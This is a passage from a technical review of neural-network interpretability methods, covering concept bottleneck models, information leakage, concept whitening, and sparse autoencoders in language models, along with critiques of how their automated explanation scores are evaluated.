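For the remaining test set, Cityscapes-Parts, Losch and colleagues annotated 100 street photographs with 40 concepts, such as wheels, building windows and tree trunks, and used these annotations only for scoring. Supervised layers scored higher than ordinary ones at every depth tested. This is better evidence than the Broden result because both the photographs and the outlines were new to the supervised channels. But many of the concepts were not new, since wheels, windows, heads and torsos are on both the training and test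 lists. Other labels, such as plain road and sky, almost coincide with output classes, which favours the unsupervised layers. The photographs also come from the training and validation sets, so the unsupervised layers were probably trained on most of them.

Selection also affects the unsupervised AUiC scores. For each depth, Losch and colleagues chose the unsupervised version with the best balance between segmentation accuracy and AUiC, then reported its AUiC. The chosen versions were not always the most accurate, as the table shows.

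| Network and layer | Ordinary network | With supervised layer | With the unsupervised layer chosen for scoring | Active channels in the unsupervised layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, early | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.7% | 33 |
| PSPNet, middle | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 18 |
| PSPNet, late | 77.6% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 19 |
| MS-OCRNet, early | 79.6% | 78.2% | 76.0% | 17 |
| MS-OCRNet, middle | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.9% | 12 |
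| MS-OCRNet, late | 79.6% | 77.3% | 77.4% | 17 |

Losch and colleagues' claim that their bottlenecks retain performance is nearly true of the supervised layer in the middle of PSPNet, which replaces 1,024 channels with 70 and loses 0.2 points. But the unsupervised layer scored at the same depth loses 5.2 points. A version with two groups of 50 channels loses only 2.1 points, but the AUiC figures don't come from that version.

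Losch and colleagues also report stability, which measures how well a channel's match holds when the cut-off changes. Unsupervised layers reach about 0.94 and ordinary ones at most 0.10. A channel that is always 0 or 1 marks the same pixels at every cut-off in between, so its high stability follows from the output format. In a control that supports this explanation, applying softmax to a supervised layer's outputs doubled its stability to 0.20 but cut its AUiC to 0.07, a third of its previous value.

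### What the named channels carry

Overlap scores cannot show whether the later layers use the channels in line with their names. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019), an earlier study of the supervised kind, tested this by setting all positive evidence for one class's concepts to zero. With the bottleneck in a middle layer, removing the building concepts cut the IoU for buildings from 91.4% to 0, while cars only fell from 93.9% to 93.2%. Removing the car concepts cut cars to 0 and trucks from 81.1% to 5.6%, but left buildings at 90.4%. The drop for trucks makes sense because they share features such as wheels with cars. These results are evidence that the channels have a functional role.

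With the bottleneck in a late layer, the same removals left an IoU of 25.5% for buildings and 25.7% for cars. The network could still find some buildings without any positive evidence for windows, doors, roofs or walls, so other channels must have carried information about them.

Losch and colleagues also replaced the relevant concepts with randomly chosen irrelevant ones from a list that includes furniture and animals. The relevant concepts gave better accuracy when the sets were small, but the difference was negligible with 86 concepts. Detecting chair legs seems unlikely to help a network label a street. More plausibly, 86 graded outputs carry enough information about any scene for the later layers to recover the classes, whatever the outputs are called. The supervised layers pass on raw sums, and a version that passed on softmax probabilities had an accuracy of 43.0% instead of 74.7%.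 Harder optimisation may explain part of that drop, but the drop is also consistent with the later layers depending on details of the raw values.

### Concept bottleneck models

The best-known networks of this type are concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply to whole pictures. One part of the network, g, predicts a list of concepts from the picture, and another part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A model might predict "black wings" and "curved beak" and then use these to name a bird's species. When both parts train together, the loss for one picture x is

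loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_j(g_j(x), c_j)

where y is the right answer, c_j is the label for concept j, and L_Y and L_j penalise errors in the answer and the concept. In a "sequential" model, g trains on the concepts first and f then learns from g's predictions. In an "independent" model, f learns from the true concept labels instead.

Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays, which the model grades for arthritis using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Jointly trained models misidentified the species in 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, but did slightly better than an ordinary network on the X-rays. Their error rate on the bird concepts was about 3%, compared with about 9% for simple classifiers trained to predict the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations.

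The model is both trained for concept accuracy and judged by it, as with Steerling-8B. Koh and colleagues take a low error rate on new pictures to suggest that the model's concepts are aligned with the true ones. They add in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can also score well if the correlation also holds in the test pictures.

### How leakage works

Leakage is information that a concept unit carries beyond the concept it is named for. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a classifier must tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Given correct yes-or-no answers, the classifier can get every 3 and 4 right but can only guess on the other eight digits, half of which are odd. If all ten digits are equally common, its best possible accuracy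 is 60%. But graded concept scores also differ among the other eight digits. A 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example, and a classifier can learn from such differences. If its accuracy exceeds 60%, the scores must be leaking information beyond whether the digit is a 3 or a 4.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a formula. If ĉ are the graded scores and c the on-off concepts, leakage is

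I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

which is how much the graded scores reduce the uncertainty about the answer once one knows the on-off concepts. It is zero if the grades add nothing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts, as when a unit for wing colour also reveals the beak shape. It also counts side channels, which let a model reach its answer without going through the concepts.

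*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure of leakage, which is information in a concept's learned score beyond the concept itself. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. Then it trains one simple classifier on the learned scores of the first few concepts and another on their true labels, and repeats this while adding concepts one at a time. True labels for nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the answer poorly, so if the learned scores do much better, they contain leaked information. The measure is the average advantage of the learned scores over the true labels.

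Leakage can be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage* points out that forcing every prediction through the listed concepts can substantially reduce accuracy, which is likely when the list is incomplete. For example, 112 attributes may not be enough to tell 200 bird species apart. But if a model gets the missing information through the unit for "curved beak", someone who reads that unit as describing the beak will misunderstand the prediction.

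### An audit of the bird benchmark

The labels behind the 3% error rate don't always describe what is visible in the photograph. Koh and colleagues replaced the annotations of individual CUB photographs with a majority vote for each species, so if most photographed crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". This removes noise, but it also applies the label to crows whose wings are out of view.

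Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels agree with the annotations of single photographs in only about 82% of cases. A model that reported exactly what annotators saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82%. Models in the audit reached about 95%, which required predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Since every species has its own list of attributes, a model could reach 100% by recognising the species and looking up its list. Above 82%, higher concept accuracy may be a sign that the units follow the picture less closely. This threshold is approximate because each photograph had only one annotator, and annotators made mistakes.

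Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well species can be identified from the concepts alone. The best classifier they trained on the true annotations of each photograph reached 37.5% accuracy, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. To find the source of this gap, they trained simple classifiers on different parts of a joint concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score.

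| Model and training labels | The model's own accuracy | From graded concept scores | From on-off concepts | From the internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Embedding, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Bottleneck, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Embedding, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

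With photograph labels, the embedding model is 15 points more accurate than a classifier that sees only its concept scores. The extra accuracy comes from information in the internal vectors, which a person reading the scores does not see. Reducing the scores to on or off lowers accuracy by another 13 points, so the graded values of the scores leak information too. With species labels, the same reduction barely lowers accuracy, because the pattern of on-off concepts already identifies the species. Some researchers treat on-off concepts as a cure for leakage, but this result shows that they can fail.

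The next comparison varied how much of the picture each concept unit could use. The units were trained only on concept labels, and a separate classifier then predicted the species from their scores.

| Area available to each concept unit | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
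| Patches of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the extra information about species therefore seems to come from outside the small region where a person would look for a concept. Small patches also hide some concepts, such as the bird's overall shape, so part of the drop comes from losing legitimate concept information. Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel model's training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network's design may affect more than patch size, and they don't treat the results as an exact breakdown of causes.

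### Whether concept units look at the right region

The 33-pixel model shows which patch produced each score. When the model was trained on species labels, its units for head concepts peaked near the head in 80% of the cases tested, but its units for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%. The body units mostly used the head instead, which is very distinctive for a species. With photograph labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, though the tail and legs stayed below 10%. These figures are an independent check because training used no information about where the parts are.

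Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant part of the bird. In the embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random region lowered it by half as much. Blurring the part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a reader would see a different species with nearly the same list of concepts. The 33-pixel model's scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than for random regions, but the head again caused most of the effect.

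Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the problem came more from the labels than from the architecture. They made pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each card and a poker hand as the answer. In two versions of the dataset, cards appeared in many combinations, but in another, each kind of hand always had the same three cards. For example, the two of hearts never appeared without the three and four of hearts.

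Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all versions and reached its highest value, 99.99%, when the combinations were fixed. Furby and colleagues traced predictions back through the network to measure how relevant each pixel was. Most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card when the combinations varied, but only a low share when they were fixed. An even spread would put a third on each card. If three cards always appear together, any one of them perfectly predicts the other two, so the loss doesn't favor using the right card.

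The result was less clear on chest X-rays. Models trained on labels for individual X-rays highlighted different regions for different findings, while models trained on fixed combinations highlighted nearly the same region for all of them. But when Furby and colleagues compared the highlights with outlines drawn by radiologists, the models trained on fixed combinations did better for some findings. For every finding, no more than about 40% of the relevance fell inside the outlines. Relevance maps can be inaccurate, so the blurring test is stronger evidence of what a unit depends on.

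Concept training can still steer a model away from irrelevant features. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, and the joint bottleneck model's was 48.2%. They explain that many species share a concept such as "black wings", so each concept appears against many backgrounds during training. Concept accuracy alone doesn't measure this benefit. However, the test changes only the background, so a model could do well on it even if its units for wing colour look at the head.

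### Correcting a concept by hand

If a concept model is wrong about a bone spur, a person who notices can correct that concept and have the model predict again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by inserting the true concept labels. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but this required correcting several groups of attributes.

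This shows that the final part of the model responds to the units in a way that fits their names, which is a kind of functional role. It is much weaker evidence of how the units get their values. Once someone has corrected every concept, the prediction is f(c), and the picture has no effect on it. Accuracy then depends only on f and the quality of the labels, and would be the same if g had produced random numbers. The independent model, whose f learned from true labels, did best on X-rays after all ten corrections, although it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections.

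On CUB, each correction also reveals part of the answer, because a species' list of attributes identifies it. Koh and colleagues corrected only concepts visible in the photograph. They call their results optimistic because they assume that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

Corrections are most informative when they fail. When Koh and colleagues inserted the true concepts into a joint X-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, the model got slightly worse. Its final part had evidently learned to use the units as something other than those concepts. Replacing f with a simpler, linear version also made corrections less effective, even though task and concept accuracy before correction were similar. Koh and colleagues conclude that those two accuracies do not predict how well corrections will work.

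Saralajew and colleagues explain how leakage can cause such failures. If the score for "curved beak" actually depends on species cues elsewhere in the picture, the final part of the model learns to use it as evidence about the species. When someone corrects the score by looking at the beak, the new number has a different meaning from the one the model learned. They tested whether the scores follow the visible evidence but did not test corrections. A useful control would be to deliberately set single concepts to wrong values and check whether the prediction changes in the direction the concept's name implies.

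### Concept whitening

A layer can also have named axes without being a bottleneck. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a batch normalization layer with a module that also removes the correlations between channels and aligns the axes with known concepts. Whitening transforms a layer's outputs z into

z′ = W(z − μ)

where μ is their average and W makes the new outputs uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Rotating z′ keeps it uncorrelated, so whitening leaves the choice of axes open. The module uses this freedom to make pictures of a chosen concept give high values along that concept's axis.

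This is close to undoing the rotation that mixed dogs and cars in the earlier example, and the same cautions apply. Chen and colleagues report that using the module in any layer doesn't hurt predictive performance. But the next layer can in principle reverse both steps, so unchanged performance is weak evidence about whether the named axes matter. Scoring the axes on the concepts they were trained to match would be circular. Switching off one axis would test whether the network relies on it.

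Removing all correlations also limits how well units can match concepts. Wheels and cars tend to appear together, so two units that tracked them perfectly would have correlated outputs. If the outputs must be uncorrelated, at least one unit has to deviate from its concept.

### Automatic labels as target and as score

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so some designers use other models to produce the labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to list concepts for each class and CLIP to estimate how well each concept fits each picture. They then trained one unit per concept to maximise the similarity between its activations and CLIP's estimates. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two sets of values after standardising and cubing them, which gives the highest activations more weight. After training,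 they removed every unit with a similarity below 0.45 on validation pictures, to keep only interpretable units.

The same measure is therefore used to train the units and to select which of them count as interpretable. If CLIP confuses a concept with something that often accompanies it, the unit learns the confusion and still passes the filter. The filter removed only 82 of 4,462 units in one ImageNet model. Oikarinen and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate how well each unit's name fitted its ten most activating pictures. The average rating was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for automatically named units in an ordinary network. These ratings are a better check than the similarity measure, but the top ten pictures cannot reveal that a name is too broad.

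Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) note in *AnyBottle* that naming units by CLIP similarity tends to miss a concept's counterexamples and exact limits. They favour tests that generate or edit pictures to find out, for example, whether a unit responds to colour or shape.

DISCOVER, by Panousis and Chatzis (2023), uses automatic labels only for scoring. It replaces a layer's activation functions with competition. The units form blocks, a softmax turns the sums within each block into probabilities, and the network draws one winner at random according to these probabilities. The winner passes on its sum and the others output zero. With 16 units per block, 6.25% of the units are active for any picture. The loss is

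loss = classification loss + KL(winner probabilities ‖ equal probabilities)

The second term measures how far the winning probabilities are from equal, ranging from zero when all 16 units are equally likely to win to its maximum when one is certain to win. It therefore discourages certainty about which unit wins, so any specialisation must come from the competition and the classification task. Since the loss contains no concept labels or CLIP scores, DISCOVER avoids the direct overlap found in the label-free bottleneck.

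The evidence for clearer units is weak, however. One score is the share of units in the final, classifying layer that CLIP-Dissect labels with the right class. Averaged over four sets of pictures, it was 78.00% for an ordinary small vision transformer, 78.05% with blocks of eight and 78.30% with blocks of 16. The score mostly tests the labelling method, because training assigns each unit in this layer to a class in every version, and the competition takes place in earlier layers. Panousis and Chatzis also highlight gains of about 7 and 10 points on one set of pictures, but these are relative to ResNet-50, a different design. On that set, the ordinary transformer scored 53.0% and the version with blocks of eight 53.1%.

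Another score uses two text models to measure how similar the units' descriptions are to the class names. With a list of 3,000 concepts, competition raised the score from 0.623 to 0.665 using one text model and from 0.169 to 0.190 using the other. With different pictures, a longer list and another matching rule, the score rose from 0.630 to 0.673 using one model but fell from 0.182 to 0.143 using the other. Comparing descriptions with class names also favours units that respond to whole classes over units that respond clearly to something smaller, such as fur.

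The most practical benefit is that a reader has fewer units to examine. In the last block of the transformer, 48 of 768 units are active for each picture with competition, compared with about 98% of them in the ordinary network. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary network's activation function rarely outputs exactly zero, so nearly every unit counts as active. In the example that Panousis and Chatzis print, the listed units with the lowest activations are all at −0.17, the function's minimum. A fairer measure would be the number of units needed to reproduce the prediction. The transformer with blocks of 16 had an accuracy of 71.1%, against 72.2% for the ordinary one, so the later layers evidently can work with few active units. Other tests would be needed to show whether people can predict which units will win, and what the winners contribute.

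## Sparse features in language models and their automatic explanation scores

DISCOVER makes units compete so that few are active at once. Anthropic had tried a softer form of competition in language models in 2022. Text has no outlined regions to compare with a unit's activations, so people or another language model have to score a language model's units.

### Competition inside a language model

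Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), changes one part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A unit normally applies a fixed function to its own sum. The replacement also depends on the other units in the layer:

SoLU(a)_k = a_k · exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j)

Here a_k is the sum of unit k, and the other factor is its softmax probability. If four units have sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the active one outputs 3.79. If the sums are 4, 0, 4 and 0, each active unit outputs only 1.96. The function therefore penalises patterns that spread over many units. Such patterns would permit superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept with its own combination of units.

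People then rated the units in randomised, blinded experiments. With SoLU, a substantially larger share of units seemed, on quick investigation, to match a concept, phrase or category, with little or no drop in performance. These ratings are an independent check because the training loss contained no human judgments. But a quick look gives only a first impression, mostly of what a unit does when it is highly active.

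That matters because SoLU on its own did reduce performance. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding a layer normalization, which subtracts the average output and divides by the standard deviation. If the sums are 1, 0, 1 and 0, SoLU shrinks the active outputs to 0.37, much less than the 1.96 above. But after normalization both patterns become 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the next layer receives the weak pattern at full strength. Elhage and colleagues warn that superposition may have survived in these smaller activations, where raters would not notice it.

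### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Anthropic (2023) later argued that the single unit is not a natural unit for human understanding, and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE leaves the language model unchanged. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few "features", each with its own direction:

x̂ = Σ z_j d_j + b

Here x̂ approximates the activation vector x, d_j is the direction of feature j, z_j is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the z values from x. The part that holds the directions is the decoder. In the standard version, the loss is

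loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second rewards sparsity. With a λ of 0.1, an error of 0.20 and activations summing to 5 give a loss of 0.70. An error of 0.35 and activations summing to 3 give 0.65, so training moves towards the sparser but less accurate version. Newer "TopK" SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

An SAE usually has many more features than there are activation values in the layer it is trained on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 values. Neither term in the loss measures whether a feature has a clear meaning, so it is a guess that sparse features will have one.

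### How an explanation score works

Nobody can inspect 73,728 features by hand, so researchers have language models describe them and score the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, for a short description of what they share.
3. Collect 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that do not.
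4. Give a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and ask which passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers. If the judge answers yes for 46 of the 50 active passages and 7 of the 50 inactive ones, the score is (46 + 43) / 100 = 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Two variants test the description on individual tokens. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In "simulation", a model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1, 9, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.95.

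All of these scores measure how well a description predicts a feature's activations. The SAE loss has no term for descriptions, but its sparsity term can still raise the scores without making the descriptions more precise. It makes features rare, and rare features get easy tests, as in the earlier example of a unit that fires only on "2000". For a unit that is active in 40% of passages, the negative examples are much harder to tell apart from the positive ones.

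### Features from transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score requires a trained network. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of these models.

| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
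|---|---|
| Trained | No change |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, except that the vectors representing tokens at the input and output stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The weights are those from before training began |
| Control | The weights stay as trained, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

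In the control, a token has no consistent representation, so there should be nothing to describe in the control's features. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had values and kept 32 of them active. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features per SAE, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one.

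In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control stays near chance. The randomised versions did relatively poorly in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, in which explanation scores differed between random and trained one-layer transformers. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction quality.

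The features themselves differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, using the passages that activate it most. A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so their features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

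A likely reason is that text is already sparse before it enters the network. Most words are rare, and each has its own vector. If the input is x = Dz, where z has few active entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same few entries along new directions. An SAE can recover those entries and find a feature for each word. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect is larger. For chess, where a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare, another group found that SAEs did considerably better on trained transformers than on random ones.

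The judge was right, because "fires on the word 'the'" correctly describes the feature and predicts when it activates. The score fails only as evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. A raw score of 0.9 therefore needs to be compared with the score from a randomised network of the same size, as with the random controls for network dissection. Heap and colleagues tested one model family and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

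### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version had fixed, random feature directions. Another let training change the directions, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. In a third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

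They compared these versions with ordinary SAEs on four measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the SAE reproduces. Probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as a profession, from texts without it. Causal editing copies some feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

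| SAE | Explained variance | Explanation score | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.88 | – | up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | – | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | above 0.7 for about 30% of features | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The columns come from somewhat different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

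Some of these baselines are less random than they sound. An explanation score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the versions with restricted directions still have a fully trained encoder. The random encoder is therefore the relevant control for this score, and most of its features scored poorly. The similarity limit of 0.8 also leaves room for a good deal of learning. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is nearly perpendicular to any given target t, but the vector 0.8r + 0.6t satisfies the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 to the target.

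The probing result is harder to dismiss. Even the random encoder came within 0.05 of the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with any concept by chance. This is the problem of picking the best match from many candidates, and here there are about 60 times as many candidates as network dissection has concepts.

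They also built artificial data with 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the simplest setting, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The artificial features are independent of each other, unlike real concepts. Still, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

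Scores based on people's labels may better distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. On image data, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that matching scores drop sharply for untrained SAEs and random activations.

### Passing the test without the explanation

The way researchers assemble test passages can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE features. In passages that activate a feature, the software marks the tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In passages that don't, it marks a fixed number of tokens, calculated from all the active tokens in the activating passages, including weak ones. The non-activating passages therefore get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

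Chen wrote a rule that answers yes whenever the number of marks in a passage differs from the number used for inactive passages. The rule uses neither the description nor the text. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. This rule has to be given the number of marks in an inactive passage. Another rule, using only the marks in a run, reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, though its advantage was not clear in a small set of runs on Gemma.

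The language models do not seem to use the shortcut. Neither of the two judges Chen examined followed the number of marks, and matching the marks did not change the typical score of the one tested. Heap and colleagues' control also supports this, since it stayed near chance. Chen's result therefore doesn't show that published scores are inflated or that published rankings are wrong, but it does show that 0.84 is unimpressive on these passages, because a rule with no information about the feature does better.

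A fairer test cuts passages at random positions, so that the peak activation isn't always in the middle. On these passages, simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when the simulator had the right description, and 0.013 when it had another feature's description. The difference shows how much the descriptions contribute. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores.

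### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also make a feature look clean even though the feature misses cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 as "feature absorption". It tends to occur when one concept always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies the word "short".

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along one axis and the word "short" along another, so that its activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature per axis reconstructs this vector by activating both features at 1, for a total activation of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), it reconstructs the vector by itself with an activation of 1.41. Neither version has any reconstruction error, but the diagonal one has a lower sparsity penalty. Training a TopK SAE also favors the diagonal feature, because it uses one active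 slot instead of two.

After training, the "starts with S" feature fires for "sun" and "seven" but not for "short". Its strongest passages all show words beginning with S, so a language model will describe it that way, and the missed words will hardly lower the explanation score. Suppose 8% of words start with S and other features have absorbed a quarter of these. Then about 2% of the words that leave the feature inactive still fit the description. If the test uses 50 active and 50 inactive words, a perfect judge will make about one mistake, and the feature will score 0.99 even though it misses 25% of the words that start with S.

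Absorption causes problems when someone uses the feature. Switching it off to remove information about first letters would leave that information intact for "short", because another feature now carries it. One can detect absorption by counting how often the feature fails to activate across all words that start with S. This requires labels from outside the SAE, just as outside labels were needed to show that AlexNet's apparent monarch detector missed monarch butterflies.

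### Tests outside the training target

SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, includes a measure of absorption and several measures that use labelled concepts or interventions. Most of these are independent of the SAE loss, but an independent test can still be bad. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the SAEBench tests for noise, agreement with known features in artificial data, and whether their scores improve as an SAE trains.

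Two tests based on switching off features did worst. Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, then switches off the features that matter most to one classifier and measures whether this harms that classifier more than the others. With 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094, and scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 switched off, scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. Scores also fell during training on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off features can remove a classifier's bias. When many features were switched off, these scores were also negatively correlated with the quality of SAEs on artificial data.

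The most reliable test was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of five. The explanation score was fairly stable, with a reliable difference of 0.016, but Chanin could not compare it with known features because the artificial data contained no language. When four similar SAE variants were each trained from three random seeds, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A small published gain on one of these tests may therefore be due only to the choice of seed.

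SAEs also did poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did this better than classifiers that used SAE features, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues defended SAEs the same year. They argued that labelled examples give an ordinary classifier an advantage when people already know the concept, but that SAEs can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

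This defence is reasonable, but it makes the quality of descriptions more important, because someone who discovers a concept through an SAE has no labels to check the description against and probably won't notice if it is incomplete or vague. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved from fully decomposing models towards work that can help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour.

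### Networks trained to be sparse

A language model can itself be trained to be sparse, without fitting a second network, as in the original form of interpretability regularization. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories. In their main model, each of the five layers has 8,192 units and keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. They scored 100 units per model using descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini.

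| Model | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 0.667 |
| Ordinary, same loss on text | 0.605 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

The models were compared at equal width, so width does not explain the gain, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from rarely active units getting easier tests. Units in the sparse model are active on an average of 0.1% of tokens, while ordinary units have no such limit. A useful control would count an ordinary unit as active only for its top 0.1% of activations, then score it again. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina also looked at 20 random units of the sparse model and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Unlike the SoLU raters, they did not do this blind.

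Their interventions are more independent. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", they searched for a small set of units, or circuit, that could still predict "eat" with all other units set to zero. Eleven units kept 95% of the original probability. Removing only those eleven left 20% of the original probability, so other units could partly predict "eat" without them. Setting the unit for hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely, consistent with the unit's name. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had circuits that reached 95% with at most 50 units, and the median size was 12.

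These circuit sizes partly follow from the design. Five layers with eight active units each allow at most 40 active units per token, or 400 over ten tokens. Eleven units is still a small fraction of that, so the constraint doesn't fully determine the result. The ordinary model with the same loss has 5,120 units, all of which could be active. Running the same search on it with the same 95% requirement would show how much smaller the sparse circuits are.

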